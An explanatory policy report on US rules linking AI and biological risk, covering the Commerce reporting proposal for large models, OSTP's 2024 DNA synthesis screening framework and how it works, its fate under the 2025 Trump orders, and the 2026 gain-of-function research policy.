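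The recommendations were not binding, but the department said that they would shape its own policy and that it would look for ways to carry them out with other agencies. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop that the leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments and wanted to do a good job, but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". The department also saw defensive uses for AI, such as monitoring disease and detecting threats.

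### The National Academies study

The order gave the Defense Department 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies for a study, but set no deadline for the study itself. The Academies had to assess how AI could increase biological risks and how it could reduce them. They also had to consider whether it was safe to let developers train models on the government's own data, especially data on pathogens. The study did not cover chemical weapons.

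According to CSET, existing US rules for research that might make pathogens more dangerous did not adequately define how much risk was too much. CSET therefore wondered what standard the experts in both studies would use to compare the risk with and without AI.

### Four steps on synthetic DNA

The order's stated reason for its DNA provisions was that AI could substantially increase the risk of someone misusing synthetic nucleic acids. The order set out four steps, each meant to build on the previous one.

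OSTP, the White House science office, had to write a framework that would encourage providers to screen their orders. The framework had to include a way to keep identifying sequences that could threaten national security, standard methods for checking orders and customers, and instructions for reporting suspicious activity. OSTP had to consult the intelligence agencies and several departments, and draw on existing guidance where appropriate.

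NIST then had to work with industry on the technical details, including specifications for effective screening, implementation guides, and ways to check that providers met the standard. It also had to develop good practice for protecting databases of sequences of concern, because such a database could help an attacker.

NIST's work was supposed to follow from OSTP's framework, but both had the same 180-day deadline. CSET questioned how industry's advice could influence a framework that OSTP was writing at the same time, and whether OSTP would consider that advice later.

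The third step made buying from compliant providers a condition of federal research money. To keep selling to federal grantees, a provider could give an attestation, a formal statement that it followed the framework. The order included no penalty for providers that did not screen, so the pressure to do so would come from the risk of losing federally funded customers.

Finally, Homeland Security had to develop a plan to stress-test providers' screening, report the results to the White House every year, and recommend improvements. An attestation shows only what a provider says it does, so without these tests the government would have had little independent evidence that screening worked.

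The order had no equivalent for the ingredients of chemical weapons, but two provisions outside section 4.4 did cover chemistry. One gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan tools for testing whether AI models could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and to carry out the plan as far as its budget and the law allowed.

The order also required security reviews of federal data that might help someone develop CBRN weapons. A council of agency data officers had 270 days to write guidelines for the reviews, and agencies then had 180 days to conduct them. If the council used all of its time, the reviews would have been due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

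### Commerce's reporting rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a single mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing dual-use foundation models or planning to. On 11 September, the bureau proposed making the reporting regular and published the details in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal.

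Under the proposed procedure, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. The bureau would reply with questions, including some about red-teaming. The company would have 30 days to answer these and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that no longer had such plans would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

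The proposal left out the biological threshold. The bureau wrote that it would cover models above 10^23 operations in "a separate survey", and gave no date for it. The rule would therefore not have required a company like EvolutionaryScale to report a model like ESM3. For larger models, the bureau still wanted the results of any tests on whether the models would help non-state actors obtain biological weapons.

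Public comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. The Biden administration never published a final rule, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* by Robusto of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. When Trump revoked the order behind the proposal, he also froze pending regulations for review. Robusto thought the rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form. The regular reports never began, and the January 2024 survey remained the government's main use of the reporting power.

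### Objections to the reporting duty

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. The drug-discovery example suggests that a small specialized model can be more worrying than a large general one, and someone can modify a finished model using far less computing than the threshold. Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Scharre noted that the computing used to train large models was doubling about every ten months, so developers could soon pass 10^26 routinely.

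Scharre responded to the last point by noting that the order told Commerce to update the thresholds as needed. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes them as a way to pick out models that deserve further scrutiny, a more modest purpose than measuring danger. Computing also has the practical advantage that a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But the thresholds do not help with a dangerous model that is too small to report, although synthesis screening may still catch a dangerous order placed with its help.

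The legal objection was to the order's use of the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that Biden had relied on a Cold War law about national defence for an order whose concerns included algorithmic discrimination and job losses. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comment on the proposed rule that the act was for emergencies. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, when he said that using the act in peacetime to collect data from companies would intrude inappropriately on their owners and workers.

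In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) replied that the critics' policy objections were stronger than their legal ones. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president gather information about whether industry can support the national defence, and Congress had broadened "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used the act for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during its 2000–2001 energy crisis.

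Bullock acknowledged that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys, and that a permanent reporting system would be new. No court ever ruled on the question. Any challenge would probably have had to come from a company the rule covered, and none of the leading AI companies had objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Bullock expected the requirement to last unless the next administration changed course, which it did three months later.

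Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a lighter reporting burden. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of every quarter and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. OpenAI's concern was reasonable, because the proposal let the bureau ask about subjects beyond those listed, and Bullock described the bureau's powers to gather information as extremely broad.

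The bureau estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time, which is very little for a company that can afford to train a model of that size. The estimate did not cover developers of biological models. Their threshold was a thousandth as much computing, so they were more likely to include small companies and university laboratories, which would have found the same paperwork harder to manage.

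## How did the 2024 screening framework work?

The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* turned voluntary guidance into a condition of federal research funding. OSTP issued it on 29 April 2024, as Biden's executive order had required, and revised it that September. Most of its technical content came from guidance that HHS had published in October 2023.

### A duty on the buyer

The framework worked through the terms of federal life-sciences research grants, which were to require laboratories to buy only from synthetic nucleic acid providers and benchtop synthesizer makers that attested to following it. It did not order private companies to screen anything, and OSTP (2024) mostly described what a provider "should" do.

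A provider could post its attestation on a public website or send it to both the customer and the agency paying for the research. In September 2024 OSTP added a requirement that someone with authority to answer for the company sign the attestation, give a point of contact and update it by 1 January each year. It also required any provider that stopped complying to tell its federally funded customers, and the agencies that held its attestation, within 72 hours. The short attestation from Twist Bioscience (2024), a large DNA provider, lists the required practices, includes the 72-hour commitment and is signed by the chief executive, Emily Leproust.

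The buyer's task was simpler. *Customers* (2024), a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told laboratories they could look for the attestation on the provider's website. The center also kept a public list of companies that had attested. Laboratories did not have to judge whether a provider's screening was adequate.

The framework defined "provider" broadly to include cloud laboratories, contract research companies and university facilities that make DNA for their own researchers. Providers also had to make sure resellers followed the rules. In rare cases, the head of a funding agency could make an exception for health or national security reasons after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

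The framework did not settle whether the many laboratories with both federal and private money could use the private money to buy from a company that had not attested. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* advised them to buy everything from attesting companies, for simplicity as well as security.

### What a provider had to do

Besides attesting, a provider had five duties, all based on the HHS guidance:

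- **Screen sequences.** It had to check every order for sequences of concern. It could use commercial software, open-source software or its own.
- **Verify customers.** It had to check the identity of every buyer, and the legitimacy of both the person and the institution behind any order for a sequence of concern.
- **Report suspicious orders.** It needed criteria for refusing an order, and had to report the orders it flagged to the relevant authorities, such as the FBI.
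- **Keep records.** The three-year minimum now covered all screening records, including the reasons for accepting a customer whose order the software had flagged.
- **Secure its data.** It had to protect customers' identities and designs, as well as any database of dangerous sequences that it held.

The last duty became more important as databases grew. A list of sequences from regulated pathogens mostly repeats public information, but a list of every sequence that scientists have shown to cause harm, including those from unregulated organisms, could help an attacker who stole it.

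Makers of benchtop synthesizers had similar duties. They had to verify the buyer and track the machine if it changed hands. Many machines need chemicals that only the manufacturer sells, and manufacturers were to sell these only to legitimate users. This extended the framework to synthesizers already in laboratories, including those whose owners nobody had checked when the machine was first sold.

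### Two stages

The funding condition was due by 26 October 2024, but the September revision added a six-month grace period. OSTP left the harder technical requirements until 13 October 2026, three years after the HHS guidance.

| | From 26 April 2025 | From 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each stretch to check | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| Sequences of concern | Best matches to regulated pathogens and toxins | The same, plus others known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
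| Short pieces that could be combined | No requirement | Look for them across a customer's orders |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Verify the buyer | Also build screening into the machine |

Nine days after the first of these dates, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, so the second stage never took effect as written.

The framework required providers to look for combinations because a piece of DNA or RNA that looks harmless, or is too short to identify, can still form part of something dangerous. From October 2026, providers were to consider the pieces in a bulk order together and compare a customer's new orders with earlier ones. OSTP also suggested that companies' records might one day help the industry find suspicious patterns across several providers. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a network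 for this purpose, with legal protection for companies that share information.

The 50-nucleotide threshold was a compromise. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026) reports that eight specialists in synthetic biology and biosecurity supported the same threshold. A threshold of 30 would have required screening for much of the trade in primers, the short pieces of DNA that laboratories use to copy and read genes. Integrated DNA Technologies alone ships about 90,000 short custom pieces a day.

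### One order through the system

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant is studying why some antibiotics fail against a regulated bacterium. It wants a 1,500-nucleotide piece of the bacterium's gene for DNA gyrase, an enzyme that the bacterium needs to copy its DNA and that some antibiotics target.

A laboratory manager ordering DNA from a provider on the Johns Hopkins list gives a name, institution, address and contact details on the order form, and the provider confirms the customer's identity. The manager also states whether the order contains a sequence of concern and whether the laboratory will use the DNA itself or pass it on. If someone else will receive the DNA, the provider has to check that person too.

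The software then examines the sequence one window, or fixed-length stretch, at a time. If the window moves one nucleotide at each step, the number of windows is the length of the order minus the length of the window, plus one. For the 1,500-nucleotide gyrase order, a 200-nucleotide window gives 1,500 − 200 + 1 = 1,301 windows. The 2026 setting of 50 nucleotides would give 1,500 − 50 + 1 = 1,451.

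The software must also check the protein that the DNA might encode. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so double-stranded DNA has six possible readings, depending on the strand and the starting letter. The Johns Hopkins center gives the matching protein windows as 66 amino acids, the units of a protein, for the first stage and 16 for the second. With all six readings included, the gyrase order needs 3,907 comparisons at the first stage and 4,357 at the second. The increase of about 12% is very little extra work for a computer.

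The shorter window makes a much bigger difference to short orders. Suppose the laboratory also wants 40 pieces of 120 nucleotides each, to test small changes in the gene:

| Order | DNA windows of 200 | DNA windows of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of 1,500 nucleotides | 1,301 | 1,451 |
| One piece of 120 nucleotides | 0 | 71 |
| Forty pieces of 120 nucleotides | 0 | 2,840 |

The framework's first stage did not require the provider to screen the 40 short pieces for sequences of concern. Under the second stage, screening them would have taken about twice as many DNA comparisons as screening the long piece.

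### False alarms and the September exemption

False alarms usually arise because related organisms share genes. More comparisons do not necessarily mean more random errors, because there are about 10^30 possible sequences of 50 nucleotides and an exact match is almost never a coincidence. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) reports a test of the SecureDNA screening system on real orders. SecureDNA flagged fewer than 1% of sequences and produced no random false alarms. Every gene it rejected was closely related to the hazard it had matched, but 15% of the matches were to sequences from regulated microbes that could not make a harmless strain toxic.

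A shorter window makes related sequences harder to tell apart because it contains fewer of the differences between them. One specialist interviewed by Cerles and colleagues said that software could need up to about 100 nucleotides to distinguish seasonal influenza from the 1918 pandemic strain. Berman (2026) says in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that flagging any 50-nucleotide match may catch more threats but also produce more false positives.

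The number of orders also affects how many harmless ones staff must review. A hypothetical provider that receives 1,000 long orders a day and wrongly flags 1% of them has ten harmless orders to review. If the 50-nucleotide rule adds 4,000 short orders a day and the error rate stays the same, staff have 50 to review, and more if the error rate rises. This added work is why providers worried more about staff than about computing.

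The software flags the gyrase order. Some windows of its sequence also occur in harmless bacteria, and the framework excludes those. Others match only the regulated species, so they count as sequences of concern even though gyrase does not cause disease. Under the April 2024 text, the provider would have had to investigate whether the laboratory was legitimate, just as it would for a toxin gene.

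The September revision allowed the provider to skip that investigation if a match posed no known risk. The exemption covered only non-viral genes whose function could not reasonably be linked to disease or toxicity. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), a compliance guide, gives DNA gyrase as an example. The exemption did not cover any sequence that could make a weakened strain of a regulated pathogen dangerous again. The provider still had to confirm the customer's identity and consider whether the order needed an export licence.

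Viruses are treated differently because they have very few genes to spare. *Innocent Until Proven Guilty* (Godbold, Ternus and colleagues, 2025) compares the virus that causes Covid-19 with the anthrax bacterium. Of the virus's 27 proteins, 24 directly exploit the host. Fewer than two dozen of the bacterium's approximately 5,700 protein-coding genes have a documented role in disease. The species is therefore a good guide to whether a viral sequence is dangerous, but a poor guide for bacterial sequences.

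With the exemption, the provider ships the gyrase order and keeps a record of its decision. If the laboratory had ordered a toxin gene instead, a reviewer would have looked into the researcher and the university, and asked whether the proposed use fitted the researcher's job. Warning signs include a home delivery address, an offer to pay more than the usual price, and a request to mislabel the package. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), based on NIST-funded workshops, reports that customers' answers vary greatly in quality and detail. The consortium suggested that NIST could help define how much evidence each level of risk requires.

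### Attestation without audit

The framework required no inspection or test and set no penalty for a false attestation. In *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, Beal and Alexanian (2025) called companies' claims about their screening unverifiable. They credited self-attestation with encouraging more companies to screen, but found that screening practices remained highly uneven. They counted 19 organizations that had publicly attested.

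In January 2025, EBRC reported that providers had no means of measuring how well their screening systems performed. Even a company that installed reputable software and followed the instructions could therefore not be sure that its attestation was accurate.

OSTP had anticipated some of this. It said it would explore independent audits, and it planned to consider updating the framework every two years. NIST prepared a set of test sequences that a third party could use to check whether a provider's screening was good enough to support an attestation, but a provider could attest without taking the test. NIST also drafted a guide to the evidence a provider might collect.

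There was also a case for starting with attestation. An audit needs a standard, and in 2024 there was no agreed list of sequences that providers should flag. Beal and Alexanian argued that strict enforcement without one would put companies in an impossible position. A cautious provider would lose legitimate customers, while a permissive one could face penalties if officials later disagreed with its judgement. Providers would then have good reason to oppose enforcement altogether. This is a strong argument against fines for disputed cases, but it does not rule out an OSTP requirement for a basic test using sequences that everyone agreed were dangerous.

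### The cost to smaller providers

Screening adds a cost that competitors can avoid by not screening. Beal and Alexanian note that a careful provider may also lose customers who want faster delivery and fewer questions. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate of about $15 an order, a figure that has stayed fairly constant as DNA has become cheaper.

Other estimates are much lower. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites £0.95 per order for checking customers' legitimacy on orders of more than 200 nucleotides. The two numbers cover different work, so they are not directly comparable, but the lower one suggests that the cost depends heavily on how a company organizes its checks and how many orders it flags.

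Screening is likely to cost small companies more per order than large ones, because every provider needs software, secure records and someone who can interpret a match, however little DNA it sells. Lowering the screening threshold to 50 nucleotides would have extended the requirement to companies that sold only short pieces and had never needed to screen.

Defenders of the framework could argue that its burden was limited, because providers could choose open-source software and the September exemption removed some of the most wasteful reviews. The funding condition also gave companies that screened an advantage in selling to federally funded laboratories. But that advantage depended on honest attestations, because a competitor that attested and then screened badly could keep its customers while spending less on screening.

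EBRC's workshops produced further ideas for reducing the cost. Providers could pay an outside service to check customers, or involve the biosafety staff at a customer's university. A researcher who regularly ordered certain sequences of concern could obtain a certificate in advance, so that providers would not each have to repeat the same investigation.

### What counts as a sequence of concern?

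The first-stage definition depended mainly on where a sequence came from. This made it fairly easy to apply, but it flagged harmless genes from regulated organisms and passed harmful genes from organisms not on the government's lists. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* describes a protein that helps an unregulated bacterium evade the immune system. When researchers put the protein into a harmless bacterium, that bacterium caused disease in mice.

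The second stage was meant to correct the second kind of mistake by adding sequences "known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity". A sequence would qualify if published experiments had shown that it directly harmed a host. An untested sequence could qualify if it resembled a tested one. OSTP listed three considerations for choosing the additions: the strength of the evidence, how widely people knew what the sequence did, and how easily someone could misuse it. OSTP did not publish a list, and promised more guidance before October 2026.

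*Innocent Until Proven Guilty* argues for a narrow reading of "sequence of concern". Its 22 authors include three NIST scientists and several people who work for providers or develop screening software. They accept that harmful sequences from unregulated organisms should count, but argue that a non-viral sequence with no known function should not, even if it comes from a regulated pathogen. In their view, a non-viral sequence should count only if it matches something that published research has shown to be harmful.

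Much of Godbold and colleagues' case is practical. The function of about 40% to 60% of predicted genes is unknown. A provider required to treat these genes as suspicious would have to question or refuse customers without being able to say what the danger is.

Godbold and colleagues would also require positive evidence that a sequence contributes to disease. Researchers often study a gene by removing it and observing whether the microbe becomes less harmful, but that result alone would not be enough. A microbe may also become less harmful when it loses a gene for ordinary growth, even though that gene would do no damage in another organism.

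The main weakness of this position is that research is incomplete, as Godbold and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. About 300 of its genes, a tenth of the genome, help it manipulate its host, but researchers know what fewer than half of them do. A rule that requires published evidence would clear some dangerous genes. The anthrax bacterium is a more favourable example because scientists have studied it thoroughly.

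*Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a gene that scientists understand too poorly to assess would probably also be hard for an attacker to use. This reasoning is reasonable for an attacker choosing genes from published papers. It would be less reassuring if AI models became good at predicting what unstudied genes do. OSTP had listed advances in predictive modelling among the reasons for updating the framework.

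*ADAPT*, which proposes a research programme on detecting AI-enabled threats, argues that vague guidance leads providers both to spend money following up harmless orders and to miss dangerous ones. NIST compared several screening tools on the same sequences, and *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* traced many of the disagreements between tools to differences in how developers defined a sequence of concern or in the methods their software used.

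Alexanian and colleagues ran about 1.1 million sequences through four screening systems to measure how much the systems disagreed. The set included regulated pathogens and toxins, their harmless relatives, and common laboratory material. The systems reached a clear consensus on 80.5% of the sequences and directly contradicted one another on 4.4%. For the rest, there was too little evidence to decide.

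The systems agreed less often on sequences from the regulated pathogens and toxins themselves, reaching a consensus on only 52.8% and disputing 8.5%. Most of the remainder were poorly understood genes, particularly from fungi, of the kind that Godbold and colleagues would clear. Even when the systems agree, they may all be wrong because they share a mistaken assumption.

The consortium behind the comparison, which includes DNA providers and software developers, then began to settle the disputes by discussion. It wrote a set of rules, each supported by scientific literature, and released the first version to its members in September 2025. Among sequences from regulated viruses, the rules reduced the number in dispute by 44.3%. Across the whole collection, the reduction was only 10.7%, because the group started with viruses that could cause a human pandemic and left most bacteria and fungi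 for 2026.

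## What happened to the framework in 2025, and why was it tied to gain-of-function research?

On 20 January 2025, less than nine months after OSTP issued the 2024 framework, Trump revoked the presidential order behind it, Biden's AI order. It was one of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda revoked by Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

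Later accounts often misreport when or how Biden's AI order was revoked. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security dates the revocation to 25 January and Epstein and colleagues to 23 January, but a March White House letter from Trump to the Speaker of the House confirms that it happened on 20 January. Some articles instead attribute the revocation to Trump's May 2025 order on biological research, which was issued more than three months later and does not mention Biden's AI order.

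### Why the framework outlasted the order

Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it. In his January order, Trump told the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". OSTP's framework remained in effect until someone did so.

The framework also reached laboratories through the terms of their grants, which the agencies set. The clearest example is the Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a letter of 22 November 2024 to the officials who manage the department's grants. It gave them 30 days to start requiring life-sciences grantees to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that had attested to following the framework. Grantees had to impose the same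 condition on anyone they funded. The department's deadline therefore fell about four months before the government-wide date of 26 April 2025.

The letter applies "until superseded or canceled". A parallel notice for contracts, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2025-03* (2024), is one of a series of letters that stay in effect until the department rescinds them. A laboratory that had accepted a grant with this condition was still bound by it on 21 January 2025, regardless of what had happened to the AI order.

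The revocation did end the instructions that agencies had not yet carried out. It removed the presidential mandates for NIST to write technical standards for screening and for Homeland Security to stress-test it. According to Epstein and colleagues, neither agency had finished its materials by then.

### The first stage comes due

OSTP had not withdrawn the framework when its first stage came due on 26 April 2025. According to *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, an online guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, providers had to comply from that day to serve federally funded customers, who would "likely" have to check that their provider complied.

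The caution was sensible because each agency had to write its own terms. The Biden administration had said the funding agencies had done so, but the Johns Hopkins center could cite public documents from only two, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The first stage began on schedule, but it is hard to say how many laboratories had binding obligations that day.

### The order of May 2025

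Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Broadly defined, it includes engineering bacteria to make insulin. The political argument is about a much smaller set of experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. Some scientists use these experiments to anticipate how a virus might evolve.

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which is mostly about gain-of-function research. Its opening section accuses the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight, and of approving federal money for life-science research in China and other countries where the United States could not expect proper safety enforcement. It warns of more such work in places without adequate safeguards, "even after COVID-19 revealed the risk".

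The order set several things in motion:

- **Foreign research.** Agencies had to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. They also had to stop funding other life-science research in those places if it could threaten health or security.
- **Domestic research.** Agencies had to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was ready.
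- **A new research policy.** OSTP had 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to revise or replace the government's 2024 policy on high-risk pathogen research.
- **A new screening framework.** OSTP had 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 framework.

It also asked for a plan to cover research without federal funding, including DNA screening.

NIH responded within two days. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) barred new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and told scientists to look for such work in their existing projects. A second notice, on 18 June, ended support for the foreign projects and suspended the rest. It allowed no exceptions, applied even to collaborations that NIH did not fund, and gave grantees until 30 June to finish reviewing their own work. Neither notice mentioned DNA screening.

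### Penalties for the buyer

The order's enforcement terms are much tougher than anything in the 2024 framework. Agencies had to write them into every life-science grant and contract, and OSTP had to build them into the new screening framework.

Under the first term, a grantee agrees that its compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money by deception. Defendants in these cases often argue that the government would have paid anyway, and a grantee that has signed this term would find that argument harder to make.

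Another term lets an agency treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the university or company that employs them. An agency can also cut off existing funding immediately and bar the researcher or institution from federal life-science grants for up to five years. Such a ban could cost a large medical school far more than the grant in question.

These terms all apply to the recipient of federal money. In DNA screening, the recipient is the laboratory that places the order, and the company that screens it usually receives no grant. Unless OSTP also found a way to check providers, a laboratory could face severe penalties for buying from a company that screened badly, while the company itself faced none.

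### The two orders compared

The main sentence on screening is nearly the same in both orders. The 2023 wording below follows the Department of Energy and Epstein and colleagues.

| | October 2023 order | May 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for screening | AI could make misuse of synthetic DNA more likely | No separate reason; the order as a whole is about dangerous pathogen research |
| OSTP's task | Write a framework within 180 days | Revise or replace it within 90 days, taking "a commonsense approach" |
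| What it should do | "Encourage" providers to screen | "Effectively" encourage providers to screen, "to minimize the risk of misuse" |
| Kind of screening | "Comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" | The same words |
| Funding agencies | Require grantees to use compliant suppliers, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" | "Ensure" that purchases are from compliant suppliers |
| Penalties | None specified | Loss of funding and a ban of up to five years |
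| Technical standards | A task for NIST | Not mentioned |
| Stress tests | A task for Homeland Security | Not mentioned |
| Review | None required; OSTP planned one every two years | At least every four years |

Some of the differences are smaller than they look. Although "ensure" sounds stronger than a duty that applies only "as appropriate", a general clause at the end of the May order limits everything in it to what existing law allows. The order also doesn't explain what a "commonsense approach" would change. OSTP could have read it as a call for fewer false alarms, a lighter burden on companies, or simply a different framework from Biden's.

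The bigger change is in how the government would check whether screening worked. Trump's order kept the word "verifiable" and added penalties, but it did not renew the two tasks that might have made verification possible. In May 2025 there was still no agreed test of compliance on which to base a penalty.

### From AI to laboratory safety

The terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" do not appear in the May order. In 2023, AI had been the White House's reason for acting on synthetic DNA. Eighteen months later, DNA synthesis screening was one clause in an order about laboratory safety and foreign research, and the order does not explain why screening moved there.

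The framework was probably tied to gain-of-function research partly for practical reasons. It needed a new presidential order behind it, and it had a lot in common with the research policy that Trump wanted to replace. OSTP had written both in 2024, both applied to laboratories as a condition of federal money, and they were due within days of each other. The research policy was to take effect on 6 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), and institutions had already prepared for it when Trump signed his order on 5 May.

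The link between DNA screening and AI was also fairly new. Officials had been discussing screening since 2006, and a provider checks an order the same way whether a person or a model designed the sequence. An administration that wanted to drop Biden's AI policy could therefore keep the screening without citing AI as the reason for it.

The two subjects still fit together awkwardly, because restrictions on gain-of-function research are mainly for qualified scientists in known laboratories whose work might go wrong, while screening is mainly for catching customers with no good reason to have the material. A virologist with a university post and a federal grant would normally pass a provider's customer checks, even when ordering DNA for an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to fund. The problems overlap most when someone rebuilds an extinct virus, which the order lists as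 an outcome of concern. That work can begin with a purchase of synthetic DNA, as the horsepox experiment did.

Supporters of screening mostly welcomed its move into the executive order on biological research. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* placed the order in a bipartisan tradition and praised its plan to strengthen screening, but warned that other parts threatened research that protects Americans from disease. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the order bold and valued it for keeping dangerous genetic material away from "bad actors". That is the original argument for screening, and it has little to do with laboratory accidents.

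### Which rule applied until November 2026?

OSTP's replacement framework was due on 3 August 2025 but appeared fifteen months late. In the meantime, laboratories had only the old framework, which the president had ordered OSTP to change. Experts disagreed about what this meant.

Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the May 2025 order rescinded the framework and left a gap in American screening policy. The Johns Hopkins center, however, noted in May 2025 that the order did not explicitly rescind anything.

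The wording of the May order favours Johns Hopkins's reading. When Trump cancelled Biden's orders in January, he wrote that they "are hereby revoked". In May he instead directed OSTP to "revise or replace" the framework within 90 days. The order has a whole section on suspending research but contains nothing that pauses the framework in the meantime. The government's own notice is consistent with this. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the web page where HHS's preparedness office hosted the framework, said that agencies "will revise or replace" it and that the page would change once a new one was available.

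The one good argument for the other reading is that the order used the same phrase, "revise or replace", for the 2024 research policy, which NIH treated as superseded at once. But the order also defined the research it covered and gave instructions for suspending it, so it immediately put something in the old policy's place. It had no interim rules for DNA orders. NIH also announced the change in a formal notice, which withdrew its earlier notice on the research policy and did not change screening.

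The framework appears to have remained formally in force until November 2026, but to have bound a laboratory only if its funding agency had made it a condition of the grant. A laboratory with the Department of Energy's terms in its award had to keep buying from companies that had attested, unless the department cancelled those terms. Under the letter's timetable, the 50-nucleotide threshold would have applied from 13 October 2026, about three weeks before the new policy. A laboratory with no such condition had only HHS's voluntary 2023 guidance to follow.

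What people did in practice fits this answer, though the evidence is patchy. A Rutgers University notice, *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*, quotes the May order but says researchers are still responsible for following the 2024 framework. It strongly recommends buying from members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Some companies, including Eurofins Genomics, kept public attestations on their websites. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* promises an update if the framework changes. The Eurofins and Molecular Assemblies statements are undated, so they are weak evidence of how carefully either company was screening in 2026.

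Epstein and colleagues have stronger evidence for their claim about confusion, because researchers told them they did not know which rules applied. Some thought the 2024 framework had replaced HHS's guidance and that both were now gone, while Epstein and colleagues thought the guidance had probably survived. A rule has little effect on what laboratories buy if they believe it has lapsed, even if it is still legally in force.

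By June 2026, Epstein and colleagues were considering whether the White House would produce a replacement at all. They suggested that a screening requirement might instead come from NIH, which was in the middle of a year-long review of its own safety and security policies. Because NIH distributes most federal money for life-science research, they expected a rule from NIH alone to bring almost every company up to its standard.

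### The July 2026 research policy

The policy required by the other half of the May order was also late, but it came first. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July, almost eleven months after the deadline. It replaces the 2024 research policy and the earlier ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017, but it does not cover DNA screening.

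The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. To fall under the ban, an experiment has to meet two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, easier to transmit or easier to spread
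- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an agent that is extinct or has been eradicated

The experiment must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming. The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

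This is slightly broader than the May 2025 order, which covered research that would "seek or achieve" such outcomes but not research that merely risked them. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an update for a federation of biology societies, explains that the new policy is based on what the research could lead to, whereas the policies it replaced relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. Providers face the same trade-off in defining a sequence of concern, since a list is easier to apply but misses whatever is not on it.

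The government will not fund research in countries of concern, or research elsewhere abroad by people or institutions it has listed. Other foreign research that could pose a threat needs a risk assessment first if the country has weak oversight.

### Independent review

Many experiments will fall into a middle category called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, where experts would expect one of the seven outcomes "with a non-trivial likelihood". The government can fund this work only after a review.

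The lead scientist first has to state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the university weigh the risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, they write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan has to change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research, and cannot just propose doing such research more safely.

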